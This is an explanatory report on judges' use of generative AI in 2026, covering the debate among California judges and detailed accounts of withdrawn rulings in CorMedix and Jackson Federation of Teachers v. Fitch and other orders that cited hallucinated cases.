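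Other judges expected much less disruption. One compared AI to e-mail and electronic filing and predicted that judges would soon wonder how they had lived without it. Another compared legal AI tools to the arrival of Westlaw, when lawyers still did their research in books. The Westlaw comparison works for finding cases but less well for summaries and drafts, since a clerk with Westlaw still had to read the cases and write the memo. However, none of the judges who feared a loss of skill described such a loss in their own chambers, and the clearest example was about students.

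One judge in the survey was happy to ask AI about the history of Malawi or a football team's starters but would not use it to decide cases. If this judge published an opinion with hallucinated citations, they would "have to give serious consideration to resigning". For judges who feel this strongly, embarrassment is a powerful reason to check. Another judge had stopped exploring AI for now because of the recent errors in other judges' opinions.

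### Is AI just another law clerk?

In April 2026, Arthur Gilbert, a retired state appeals judge, criticized AI in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper. He had read that the Los Angeles court was trying out Learned Hand, an AI tool named after a famous American judge. In *'The horror! The horror!'*, Gilbert (2026) compared AI to a worm that might take over people's ability to think and judges' ability to decide cases. He also asked ChatGPT for two paragraphs against AI in his own style, printed them without warning, and then revealed their source. It bothered him that he thought they were "not bad".

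Lawrence Riff, who supervises the Los Angeles court's civil judges, replied three days later in *No 'Horror' here* (Riff, 2026). He accused Gilbert of catastrophizing about a tool that might someday help with first drafts. Civil filings had risen greatly, and the court was cautiously looking for ways to cope. Riff quoted the court's executive officer, who said that AI would not make judicial decisions and that the court was exploring it only for administrative and research support. But writing a first draft of an opinion goes beyond research support, and Jessner, who sits on the same court, told Wu that she used AI to help draft rulings.

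Riff also attacked a sentence about a "digital oracle" as Gilbert's, but ChatGPT had written it, as Gilbert's column explained two paragraphs later. The senior judge made this mistake while arguing that courts could handle AI carefully. It was harmless in a letter to a newspaper, but careful reading should have caught it.

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, gave a more substantial reply in *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* (2026). She argued that every objection Gilbert raised to AI applies equally to law clerks and staff attorneys, whose drafts American courts have relied on for more than a century. As an example of current delays, she described a single mother whose motion has sat in a pile for 14 months. She also cited high rates of trauma and exhaustion among judges, and a Gallup poll in which confidence in the courts had fallen to 35%. McCormack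 has led the American Arbitration Association, which has developed its own AI arbitration platform, so she is not a neutral observer.

Her comparison does show that anyone who accepts drafts from clerks needs a reason to refuse them from AI. Gilbert (2026) gave his on 4 May in *The horror of misunderstanding*. He said he was afraid of the technology because it works so well that people come to depend on it. With his clerks, he talked, argued and yelled until they had worked out an answer. A judge can ask a chatbot follow-up questions too, but if Posner is right, its explanation may have little to do with how it reached the answer. Gilbert admitted that he uses AI himself to summarize long, boring e-mails and the occasional article.

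The comparison is also weakest in courts where judges have no team of clerks, which is where Wu reported that the time savings could matter most. In those courts, AI does the work a clerk would have done, and only the overloaded judge is there to check it.

Michael Kelley, a judge in Paso Robles, California, answered McCormack on 20 April in *Does the future of judging look like Billings Learned Hand*. Kelley (2026) accepted that AI may make courts more efficient but argued that it cannot replace human judgment and reasoning, or the legitimacy of a written decision. The argument continued on 28 August, when Kralik (2026), a retired Los Angeles judge, discussed the court's experiments in *Keep humans on the bench*. On 8 September, Riff (2026) repeated in *Los Angeles Superior Court* that human judges would always make the decisions.

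In *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?*, Elie Mystal (2026), The Nation's justice correspondent, raised a different objection to handing over judgment. He argued that private companies own these systems and keep their workings secret, so nobody can examine how they reach their results or argue against that reasoning on appeal. His main evidence was COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, which ProPublica found in 2016 to be biased against Black defendants. But COMPAS produces risk scores, while a judge who drafts with a chatbot still has to publish reasons that the losing side can attack. Mystal's point applies more directly when AI has shaped the judge's view and the ruling does not mention it. Posner expects judges to use AI increasingly without always acknowledging it.

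### How much time would AI save?

The case for AI depends heavily on caseloads. Broadband Breakfast reported that speakers at a Stanford conference on 16 April described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings and said three quarters of litigants had no lawyer. Yvonne Campos, the San Diego judge who had surveyed her colleagues, said some of them used ChatGPT and Claude to do quick legal research and check the arithmetic in child support orders. Daily Journal's *Judges are using AI to manage caseloads* (2026) reports that she gave crushing caseloads as the main reason.

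Shlomo Klapper, the founder of Learned Hand, told the same audience that eight in ten state court hearings are delayed. He also said that federal filings had grown by 346% since 2004 with no matching increase in judges, which would mean more than four times as many cases for each judge. Broadband Breakfast gives no source for the 346% figure, which needs one because Klapper sells AI to courts.

There was also little evidence that AI saved time. Patterson called his court's early results "very positive" but gave Wu no figures. Rodriguez timed himself writing his own 130 pages of findings before his experiment with Merlin, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. But he already knew the case when he tested the tool, so the comparison can't show how much time AI would save a judge who was new to the case.

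More cases may also take up any time judges save. Klapper expects AI to make legal services cheaper and litigation more common. Gilbert and several judges in the survey complained that people without lawyers already use AI to produce long, sophisticated-looking filings that are often frivolous. McCormack argued that making judges more productive would increase demand for them, which is reassuring for judges who fear for their jobs but also a reason to doubt that backlogs will shrink as much as she hopes.

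The Stanford session was the least polarized discussion of the month. Its program, Stanford Law School's *Beyond Efficiency* (2026), asked which uses of AI in courts help and which cause problems, without treating the technology as inherently dangerous or beneficial. Navin was similarly measured, telling Wu that adoption was "real, but it's early" and that he did not sense overwhelming use by judges. If he was right, the damage up to April was probably limited, but the judges who vouched for AI also had little experience with it.

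### What the two sides disagree about

Some of this is a disagreement about values. A person who thinks, like Gilbert, that judges should work out hard cases by arguing with other people will not change their mind because a tool's error rate falls. But much of the dispute depends on factual claims:

- Judges and clerks who use AI check it well enough to catch invented cases before a ruling goes out. Rodriguez, Patterson and Jessner depend on this, and the judge with thousands of cases doubted that everyone would do it.
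- AI tools built for legal work are now accurate enough for judges to use with ordinary checking. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters told Wu that theirs had improved significantly.
- AI summaries lose details that change the outcome of cases, and usually nobody finds out. This is Greenfield's claim.
- AI drafts contain more errors than law clerks' drafts, or errors that are harder to spot. McCormack's comparison works only if this is false.
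- AI saves more time than judges and clerks spend checking it.
- Regular use of AI makes judges and clerks worse at legal analysis.
- When an AI error does get into a ruling, the losing side or an appeals court puts it right before it does much harm.
- AI errors damage the authority of courts. Wu's unnamed experts feared that they could, while McCormack thought that overloaded courts were the greater threat to public confidence.

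## What went wrong in the New Jersey and Mississippi rulings of 2025?

On 23 July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented material. Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit, and Henry Wingate of Mississippi had blocked a state law. The dispute of April 2026 depended partly on whether chambers check AI output well enough and whether the losing side catches what they miss. These two cases offer unusually good evidence on both questions because the judges later had to explain themselves. Senator Grassley sent each judge written questions on 6 October 2025, and they answered two weeks later in letters to Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office.

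Both judges blamed unreviewed early drafts that their staff had prepared with the help of a chatbot. That explains most of what happened in New Jersey but less of what happened in Mississippi, where even the corrected order cited a case that does not exist.

### The CorMedix opinion

*In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation* is a suit by shareholders who accuse a drug company of misleading investors. CorMedix and six individual defendants asked the court to dismiss the complaint, which the shareholders had already amended three times. Neals's written opinion listed their grounds, which included a rule that plaintiffs must describe an alleged fraud in detail, and the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. That act requires shareholders to identify each statement they consider misleading and explain why, so the defendants' exact words are central to the case.

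Neals denied the motion on 30 June 2025, allowing the suit to continue. On 22 July, Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, wrote to him about a series of errors in the opinion. Lichtman said the company was only pointing out the errors and was not asking for reconsideration, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*.

In a letter to Neals, the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) set out the errors in the opinion. In three places, the opinion gave the wrong outcome for a case it cited. It indicated that a court had denied a motion to dismiss when the court had granted it. It also attributed quotations to earlier decisions that do not contain them. Nobody seems to have accused Neals of citing a nonexistent case, so someone would have had to read the cited decisions to find these errors.

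All three misstated outcomes appeared to support the shareholders. A judge who denies a motion to dismiss will naturally cite other judges who did the same, but the actual results in these three cases favored the defendants.

The opinion attributed two more quotations to the defendants, but neither appears in the sources it cited. It quoted Joseph Todisco, one of the individual defendants, as saying publicly that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also quoted the company as announcing in October 2019 that it had "all necessary controls and processes" in place for approval.

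Grassley's letter first describes these as quotes that the defendants "allege they never made". Lichtman's wording, which the letter quotes a page later, was that the defendants "are not alleged to have made" them. The difference matters because a judge considering a motion to dismiss takes the complaint's factual allegations as true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, not what the defendants really said. If the shareholders never alleged a statement, it had no place in that analysis, whether or not Todisco ever said something similar.

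The next day, Neals wrote in a short docket order that the opinion had been "entered in error", told the clerk of court to remove it and promised a new one. The opinion had been public for 23 days, long enough for lawyers in another case to rely on it.

Neals issued the new opinion on 19 August and again denied the motion to dismiss, which left the parties where they had been 50 days earlier. This is only weak evidence that the errors had not decided the outcome, because the same judge considered the motion both times and had already announced a result.

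### What Neals explained and what he left out

Reuters had already reported, citing an unnamed source, that a "temporary assistant" in Neals's court had used AI. Neals confirmed this in his letter of 20 October, explaining that the assistant was a law school intern who had used ChatGPT for legal research on the case without permission and without telling anyone. Chambers policy prohibited generative AI for research and drafting. The intern's law school also had a strict policy against using generative AI in internships, and later told Neals that the student had broken that policy. Neals added that the intern had no access to sealed or confidential information.

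Until then, Neals had told his staff about the ban only orally. He has now put it in writing for all law clerks and interns, pending permanent rules from the Administrative Office. He also said he had strengthened his system of reviewing opinions, but did not explain how. The stronger review is probably the more important change, because an intern who ignored an oral ban and a school policy might also have ignored a written ban, and then only a careful reader could have stopped the errors.

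Some of the errors remain unexplained. Legal research with ChatGPT could easily produce misdescribed cases and false quotations from judges. It is a less obvious source of the errors in statements by CorMedix and Todisco, which concern the facts of the dispute. The intern may have used ChatGPT for more than research, or a person may have made those mistakes without it. Grassley had asked what caused each error and whether anyone used AI on the August opinion, but Neals did not go through the errors or address the question about the August opinion.

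He called the episode "unfortunate and unforeseeable", but "unforeseeable" is hard to accept. Grassley's letter cites articles from March and April 2025 about lawyers who had got into trouble for fake citations, including a Massachusetts lawyer whom a court fined $2,000. Neals must also have seen some risk, because he had banned the tools.

Grassley was wrong, however, to complain that the August opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals pointed to footnote 13, on page 10, where he had written that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and then withdrew it. But the footnote contains nothing about false quotations or ChatGPT. A reader in August could have learned that a draft had been issued by accident, but not that it had any problem beyond being unfinished.

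When the Senate Judiciary Committee published the letters, it announced that both judges had admitted their staff used generative AI to draft the orders. Neals had admitted only that an intern used it for research. The committee also described his new policy as a ban on AI in drafting, omitting the ban on AI in research that the intern had violated.

### The Mississippi restraining order

The Mississippi case, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, challenges House Bill 1193, a 2025 state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and colleges. Among other things, the law bars these institutions from requiring diversity training and from running offices or courses that promote listed concepts (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). A school that violates it twice can lose state funds. Teachers,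 professors, students, parents and several organizations sued in June 2025. The first defendant, Lynn Fitch, is the state's attorney general.

Wingate issued a temporary restraining order against the law on 20 July. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, later listed the order's errors. The most detailed accounts of that list are Arrington's and *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026).

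The order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association, the Black Student Union at Jackson State University and the Mississippi chapters of the sorority Delta Sigma Theta. These names are not obviously fake. Searching for them online would not have revealed a problem, so catching the mistake required comparing the order with the complaint.

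The restraining order also listed two extra defendants, the commissioner of higher education and the state superintendent of education. Arrington writes that no one had sued them, while Robinson reports more cautiously that the plaintiffs had not sued them "in those roles". Either way, the error mattered because a restraining order tells defendants what they must not do, and this one misidentified who had to obey it.

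Other errors concerned the evidence. According to the order, three universities or colleges had already cancelled DEI programs because of the law, but nothing in the record supported this. The order also cited declarations (written statements made under penalty of perjury) from four people. The appeals judges couldn't find these people in the record and thought they "may not even exist".

Finally, the order misquoted the law it was blocking. Four phrases it attributed to House Bill 1193, including "institutional bias" and "race or sex scapegoating", are not in the statute.

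These errors appear to concern central issues. People seeking a restraining order have to show that they are likely to suffer serious harm without one, and testimony about cancelled programs is the sort of evidence that would show it. The wording of a law also matters a great deal in deciding whether it is constitutional. A reader could have found the errors by checking the complaint, the statute and the list of filings, without any legal research.

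### The corrected order

The attorney general's office found the errors within two days. On 22 July, it filed a motion, unopposed by the plaintiffs, to clarify or correct the order. The state listed the false parties and allegations, the missing declarations and the misquotations of the statute, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*.

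On 23 July, Wingate granted the motion and replaced the original order on the docket with a corrected version. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that the new document had a filing stamp of 20 July but a signature dated 22 July. The Fifth Circuit called this backdating.

Wingate (2025) defended the handling of the docket in his letter to Conrad. He said his law clerk had updated the entry for 20 July to show that a new order had replaced the old one, and had entered a separate order on 23 July granting the state's motion. Someone who read the docket carefully could therefore have learned about the replacement, but someone who opened only the order would have seen a document stamped 20 July, with no original to compare it with.

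According to Robinson, the appeals court also found that Wingate had replaced the order "without explanation". But the law firm Ropes & Gray quotes a notice of correction, sent to both sides two days after the state's motion, in which Wingate's court acknowledged "clerical errors referencing improper parties and factual allegations". The notice did not explain where the errors had come from.

On 28 July, the state asked Wingate to put the original order back on the docket and attached a copy to its motion. The state's lawyers expected the case to reach the Fifth Circuit, News From The States reported, and argued that the appeals judges would need a complete record of what the court had issued.

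The corrected order cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a 1974 decision of the Fourth Circuit, a different federal appeals court. Mississippi Today searched for the case and concluded that it either did not exist or had the wrong citation.

The *Cousins* error was the easiest kind of AI error to detect, yet it remained after all the others were corrected, probably because the state had not listed it. The judge's chambers seem to have fixed only what the state complained about. A law clerk who had just learned that the order contained false parties, evidence and quotations had good reason to look up its cases too.

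Wingate refused on 1 August to restore the original order. He relied on his inherent authority to correct such errors and on Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a court correct clerical mistakes and errors arising from oversight or omission. He noted that neither side had asked him to lift or change the restraining order. He also held that a court has no duty to "preserve superseded orders containing clerical errors once corrected", and wrote that no further explanation was warranted.

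A clerical mistake is ordinarily something like a wrong date or an arithmetic error, and citing four witnesses who had given no evidence does not fit that description well. Grassley asked Wingate how such errors differed from the nonexistent citations in another of his cases, where a magistrate judge had made a lawyer explain under oath how they got into a brief. Wingate did not respond to the comparison. He said he had used "clerical" to mean that chambers had failed to confirm certain information, as opposed to making errors in "core legal reasoning" or the final judgment. Most lawyers would define the word much more narrowly, and his distinction depends on the false information having had no effect on the reasoning.

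### Wingate's explanation

In the letter of 21 October, three months after the restraining order, Wingate disclosed that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool that answers questions in prose. He wrote that the clerk used it "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to synthesize public information on the docket and gave it nothing confidential.

It is hard to tell from Wingate's letter how much of the order Perplexity wrote. News From The States later reported that Wingate had admitted his clerk used AI "to write an order", while Law360's *'Grave Errors'* blamed the judge's own careless use of AI tools. The letter does not support Law360's version and is too vague to confirm or rule out the other. But if the clerk used Perplexity to summarize the docket, it failed badly, since the docket would have shown who the parties were and what they had filed.

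Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight", meaning that a draft was posted without first going through his chambers' usual review, which includes cite-checking tools.

The explanation may well be true of the original order, but it does not account for the replacement. If the corrected order went through the usual review, the review failed to catch a citation to a case that newspaper reporters could not find. If it did not, chambers skipped the review twice in a few days, the second time already knowing about the problem. Wingate's letter does not mention *Cousins*, although Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July.

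Neither judge explained how an unfinished draft got onto the docket or said whether he had read it first. This matters because the judge's signature is supposed to be the last check in chambers. Arrington writes that Wingate signed the restraining order on 20 July. If so, he either did not read it closely or did not notice that it described parties and witnesses who weren't in his case.

The two letters are also suspiciously alike. Both judges wrote, "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." They described their usual review in almost the same words, gave the same reason for removing the flawed ruling and began their answers about litigants' use of AI with the same words. Wingate also twice gave his case a number beginning with 21, for 2021, as the *CorMedix* number does, though the plaintiffs in his case sued in 2025. Perhaps the judges, or someone helping them, worked from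 a shared draft. That would not be improper, but it would make the letters less useful as independent accounts of how such errors happen.

(Grassley's letter to Neals has its own slip. A footnote names Wingate as the judge in *CorMedix*.)

Wingate said he had taken appropriate action over the law clerk's conduct, but did not say what it was. He also changed the procedures in his chambers. A second law clerk must now independently review every draft opinion, order and memorandum decision before it reaches him, and staff must print all the cited cases from Westlaw and attach them to the final draft.

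Printing the cases is a simple and rather good idea, because nobody can print *Cousins* from Westlaw and the missing printout would expose it. The printouts would not have caught the false plaintiffs, the declarations or the misquoted statute, which made up most of the errors. Catching those depends on the second clerk comparing the draft with the case file. Unlike Neals, Wingate did not report banning generative AI.

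Grassley had urged both judges to put the flawed rulings back on their dockets, but they declined. They said they did not want anyone, particularly people representing themselves, to cite the rulings. That concern is reasonable, but clearly labeling the rulings as withdrawn would have addressed it while keeping the originals available. In both cases, a copy remained in the court file because the losing side had attached one to its complaint about the errors. Wingate had also checked that the clerk of court would keep a copy under the usual rules for records.

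### The Fifth Circuit's decision

Wingate later issued a preliminary injunction against parts of the law, and the state appealed. On 21 August 2026, the Fifth Circuit told the lawyers to prepare to argue whether the case should go to another judge. The state wanted the case reassigned, according to the Star Herald's *State argues Fifth Circuit should remand Mississippi's anti-DEI law case*.

At the hearing, Judge Jerry Smith pointed out that Wingate had issued the restraining order based on names and statements "that didn't even exist". Legal Tech Monitor's *Serious matter 5th Circuit weighs reassignment after judge used AI to draft* (2026) reports that Smith then asked whether the court could be confident that this "didn't infect his ultimate reasoning". Wingate had, in effect, answered that the errors were separate from the reasoning, but an outsider can't check this. When an order cites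 false evidence as a reason for its result, removing that evidence and keeping the result does not show that the judge would have reached it anyway.

The court ruled on 22 October 2026, in case number 25-60496. It vacated the preliminary injunction, sent the case back and directed the chief judge of Wingate's district to reassign it to another judge "for all further proceedings". Smith wrote the opinion, and Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined it. They called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and accused Wingate of issuing "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". They also found that *Cousins*, the case Mississippi Today had been unable to find 15 months earlier, did not exist.

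The opinion contains two different kinds of criticism that are easily confused. One concerns invented material, such as the 11 plaintiffs, the four declarations, the phrases missing from the statute and *Cousins*. Anyone with the case file and a legal database can verify these factual errors. According to Robinson's summary of the decision, they appeared in the July restraining order and its replacement, not in the injunction that the court vacated.

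The other criticism is that Wingate misread real Supreme Court decisions. Appeals courts routinely deal with such criticisms, and district judges misread precedents, or read them in ways that appeals judges rejected, long before they had chatbots. Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. The remark about an AI agent is better read as sarcasm than as a finding. The panel relied on Wingate's own explanation of how AI came into the case, which covers the early draft of the restraining order and does not connect AI to his reading of the Supreme Court decisions in the later injunction.

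The fabrications were clearly important to the decision to change judges, but the plaintiffs might have lost the injunction on appeal even if nobody in Wingate's chambers had used Perplexity.

Appeals courts rarely take a case away from a judge. The Fifth Circuit uses two tests to decide whether to do so. Under the more demanding one, the court weighs whether the judge would have trouble setting aside earlier views, whether reassignment would preserve the appearance of justice, and how much work a new judge would have to repeat. The more lenient test is met if someone might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. According to Arrington, the panel applied both tests and found that they were met.

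The Fifth Circuit had already taken two cases from Wingate in 2016 because he had repeatedly failed to rule on pending motions, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge is tossed from two cases for repeated failure to rule*. Those cases had nothing to do with AI, but they show that the court used reassignment to address serious problems in the handling of a case before AI hallucinations became an issue.

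The third member of the panel, Judge Catharina Haynes, joined only the opinion's final paragraph, which contains the orders to vacate the injunction and reassign the case. All three judges therefore agreed on the outcome, but only two endorsed the harsh language about Wingate and the criticism of his legal analysis. Haynes wrote three sentences of her own, in which she did not explain why she did not join the rest. She wrote that the new proceedings should ensure that teachers remain free to teach students not to discriminate, as set out in Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination.

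The panel left the new judge to decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional, and gave about ten pages of instructions on how to read the statute and which law to apply. It did not sanction Wingate. Robinson contrasts this with the treatment of lawyers, who can face fines and referral to the bar for filing fabricated citations.

Mississippi can enforce the whole law again while the case continues, according to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026). The teachers and students who sued had no part in writing the flawed order, but they must now argue for an injunction again, before a judge new to the case.

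They could also ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal. The usual deadline is 14 days, which would have been 5 November unless the court extended it. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report of such a request or of any action by a new judge.

### How the two cases compare

| | CorMedix (New Jersey) | Fitch (Mississippi) |
|---|---|---|
| Who used which tool | A law school intern used ChatGPT, against chambers policy | A law clerk used Perplexity |
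| Stated purpose | Legal research | Summarizing the public docket for a draft |
| Check that chambers skipped | The usual review of drafts, including cite-checking | The same, and the corrected order still cited a nonexistent case |
| Who found the errors | CorMedix's lawyers | The state's lawyers, then Mississippi Today (*Cousins*) |
| Time to correction | 23 days to withdrawal and 50 to a new opinion | 3 days to a corrected order, but *Cousins* was still in it 15 months later |
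| What followed | A new opinion with the same result | The appeals court vacated the later injunction and reassigned the case, with no sanction |

Wingate's correction was much faster than Neals's, but much worse. Neals withdrew his whole opinion and took almost four weeks to produce another, while Wingate signed a new order the day the state complained. Wingate was under more pressure because his restraining order was blocking a state law, which would have taken effect if he had simply withdrawn the order. But he could have kept the order in force for a few days while a clerk checked every line, or issued a short order without the disputed material.

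The cases also ended differently for a procedural reason unrelated to the judges' conduct. A party can normally appeal a preliminary injunction immediately, but not a refusal to dismiss a lawsuit. CorMedix would usually have had to wait for a final judgment, and many shareholder suits settle before then. As a result, no appeals court has examined Neals's opinion as the Fifth Circuit examined Wingate's orders. Nobody outside Neals's chambers has tested his account of the intern and the draft, and the lack of criticism from an appeals court does not show that the account is complete.

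## How does a lawyer's invented citation get into a judge's order?

In the New Jersey and Mississippi cases, someone who worked for the judge used a chatbot. But a court can issue an equally bad order when nobody in chambers uses AI, because judges take a lot of their text from the parties. A lawyer, or a party without one, may cite an invented case in a brief, and the judge may believe it. A lawyer may also include the case in a proposed order, which the judge then signs.

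In Ruth Calder's suit, the judge might rule at the hearing that the case can go ahead and ask Calder's lawyer to draft the order. The lawyer would probably start from the brief, which already sets out the winning argument, and copy the citation to *Marlow v. Tidewater Freight* into the order with the rest of it.

In a Georgia divorce case, the trial court cited cases that AI had likely invented. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases* (2025) that American courts had probably received hundreds of filings with AI-invented citations, but that he had never before seen a court note that a judge had used such a citation.

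### Shahid v. Esaam

Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce from Nimat Shahid in April 2022. He served her by publication, giving notice through a published announcement instead of delivering the papers, and the court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 Shahid asked the court to reopen the case. She said she had moved to Texas after they separated and that Esaam had not made the reasonable effort to find her that the law requires before using publication. If she was right, the court may have had no power over her when it ruled.

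After a hearing, the trial court denied Shahid's request in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals noted that both cases had appeared earlier in a filing by Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch. That filing cited seven cases, none of which seem to exist. The order also named Lynch as the person who prepared it.

On appeal, Shahid pointed out the two fake cases. Lynch's brief did not address them and cited 15 cases, 11 of them bogus. Seven did not exist, and four were real decisions that had nothing to do with what Lynch cited them for. Lynch cited one of the fakes to support a request for legal fees that Georgia law doesn't allow.

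On 30 June 2025, the appeals court vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It also imposed a $2,500 penalty on Lynch, the most its rules allow, payable to Shahid.

The appeals court had not received a transcript of the original hearing. When a transcript is missing, Georgia's appeals courts normally presume that the trial court followed the law, but the judges held that two nonexistent cases in the order were enough to rebut the presumption. If Lynch had supported the same result with real decisions, Shahid's appeal might well have failed because of the missing transcript.

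Watkins wrote that the oddities in Lynch's filings suggested the use of generative AI, but that the judges could "only speculate" about how the appeal brief came to cite nonexistent cases. They made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the two fake cases into the trial court's order, because an appeals court corrects legal errors and does not take evidence.

Watkins added that the share of bogus citations in the brief, 73%, was consistent with a general-purpose chatbot, and cited research in which such tools hallucinated at least 75% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the research measured wrong answers to questions about what courts had decided, not the share of bad citations in a brief. How the citations got from Lynch's filing into the order is much better documented than what software produced them.

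### Why judges sign other people's drafts

Judges use proposed orders mainly to save time. The lawyer who argued a motion already knows the papers, and a busy state judge may have no law clerk to write the order. Volokh described the practice as common in many state courts. The California Court of Appeal accepted in *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026) that trial courts must often rely on the parties for written orders.

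Complaints about judges adopting lawyers' drafts predate chatbots. Lawyers for Rodney Reed, a Texas prisoner facing execution, accused a judge of rubber-stamping the state's proposed findings after a 2021 hearing instead of thinking independently, according to the Innocence Project's *Judge at Rodney Reed’s Innocence Hearing Abandoned His Duty*. When a lawyer uses AI to write the draft, it may also contain invented law, and the lawyer may not know.

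The usual check is whether the draft matches what the judge decided. In the dog case, a court commissioner acting as a temporary judge approved a draft as matching the oral ruling, but both of the cases it cited were fake.

The California appeals judges demanded more, writing that both the court and the parties must verify that every citation in an order is genuine and supports the point. They also held that a judge who relies on invented cases for a material part of a decision abuses judicial discretion, which is a ground for reversal. They recommended that California's Judicial Council consider rules for checking orders that the parties draft. The Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reported that the commissioner had since become a Superior Court judge.

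Someone in chambers has to look up and read every case in the draft, which uses up some of the time the draft was supposed to save. Some judges have tried to shift more of this work to the people who file. Eleven days after *Shahid*, a judge in Atlanta issued Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025), which requires certified citations in briefs and proposed orders, including those from people without lawyers. A colleague issued a similar standing order in July 2026. The requirement may make a careless lawyer check the citations, but a judge who relies on the certificate is still trusting the lawyer.

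### Four more orders in 2026

Between March and June 2026, appeals courts in California and Georgia found invented cases in at least four more orders, including the one about the dog. Another order came from a murder case, *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, in which Land (2026) wrote for the Georgia Supreme Court. The California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026) concerned a child whose mother said his father was hitting him. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) describes *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, in which former school principals alleged race discrimination.

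| Case | Who wrote the false text | Who pointed it out | Evidence of AI | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and Munoz (California, 5 March) | Munoz's lawyer cited the cases, and Torres's lawyer put them in the order | Torres, on appeal | Munoz's lawyer conceded she may have used it | Order affirmed |
| Payne (Georgia, 5 May) | The prosecutor | The Georgia Supreme Court | The prosecutor admitted it | Order vacated |
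| H. C. (California, 28 May) | The father's lawyer, in a brief | The mother's lawyer, before the ruling | None in the opinion | Ruling reversed, new judge |
| Henry County (Georgia, 10 June) | The principals' lawyer | The appeals court, in its opinion | The court called a case "hallucinated" | Order overturned |

*Payne* had the highest stakes. Hannah Payne, sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years for murdering Kenneth Herring and related crimes, asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, the prosecutor, wrote both the brief opposing the request and the proposed order denying it. According to Law&Crime, Leslie's draft was 37 pages long and the order the judge issued in September 2025 was 33. Someone in chambers may have cut the draft, but the order still contained its false citations.

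The state's highest court heard the appeal on 18 March 2026. Court TV's *Court that denied Hannah Payne new trial cited nonexistent cases* reported that Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie the order cited at least five cases that don't exist and at least five more that don't support the point, three of them with invented quotations. Leslie replied that her draft had been revised. Peterson pointed out that the nonexistent cases were also in her own brief.

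The court gave Leslie ten days to explain, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). On 27 March she admitted that she had used AI for the briefs and the proposed order without checking its citations, and identified 12 more cases that did not support her arguments. The justices suspended her from practicing before them for six months and ordered the trial court to write a new order, with no lawyer from either side drafting it. They did not decide whether Payne should get a new trial, so her request was undecided again almost eight months after the judge had denied it.

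In *Henry County*, the principals' lawyer cited an invented case, misquoted real ones, ignored binding Georgia precedent and applied federal law on motions to dismiss. The appeals court called it "regrettable" that the trial judge caught none of this. *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* (Elletson, 2026) reports that the court also held the school district immune from some of the claims. The decision came five weeks after the state's highest court had urged trial judges to review proposed orders with AI in mind, but the trial judge had almost certainly signed the order before then.

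### A judge who had a warning

In *H. C.*, the citation came from a closing brief rather than a proposed order. The father's lawyer filed the brief after four days of evidence and cited *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.*, supposedly a 2005 decision. The mother's lawyer promptly told the judge that the case did not exist at that citation and that the brief misstated the legal definition of abuse. The judge ruled for the father anyway and copied the disputed passages almost word for word, including a missing space.

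The misstated definition probably did more harm than the fake case. California law lists four kinds of abuse, and any one is enough. The brief, and then the ruling, required one of the four, a reasonable fear of imminent serious injury, in every case. A judge who applied that test could find that a father had hit his son and still refuse the order.

The ruling leaves out one word, "objectively", from a sentence that the mother's lawyer had criticized. Someone may have edited the passage with that criticism in mind and still left the fake case in. The citation was also wrong on its face, because it paired the year 2005 with a series of law reports that began more than a decade later. But a search for the case name alone would have turned up a real custody case from 2004, which might have reassured a hurried reader.

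The appeals court reversed the ruling 17 months later and sent the case to another judge. The opinion never mentions AI, so a person may have invented the citation or garbled a real one.

### How a Reddit post became law

The dog case shows how an invented decision can become more convincing as it passes from one document to the next. Leslie Munoz got *Marriage of Twigg* from a Reddit article about pet custody by the blogger Sassafras Patterdale. Her cousin Roxanne Bonar, a lawyer who represented her for free, cited *Twigg* and another fake case in a letter to the lawyer for Munoz's former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos. Munoz also cited *Twigg* in a declaration to the court.

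Torres's lawyer did not question either of the fake cases the other side had cited. When the commissioner ruled against Torres and told Torres's lawyer to write the order, she included both cases in it.

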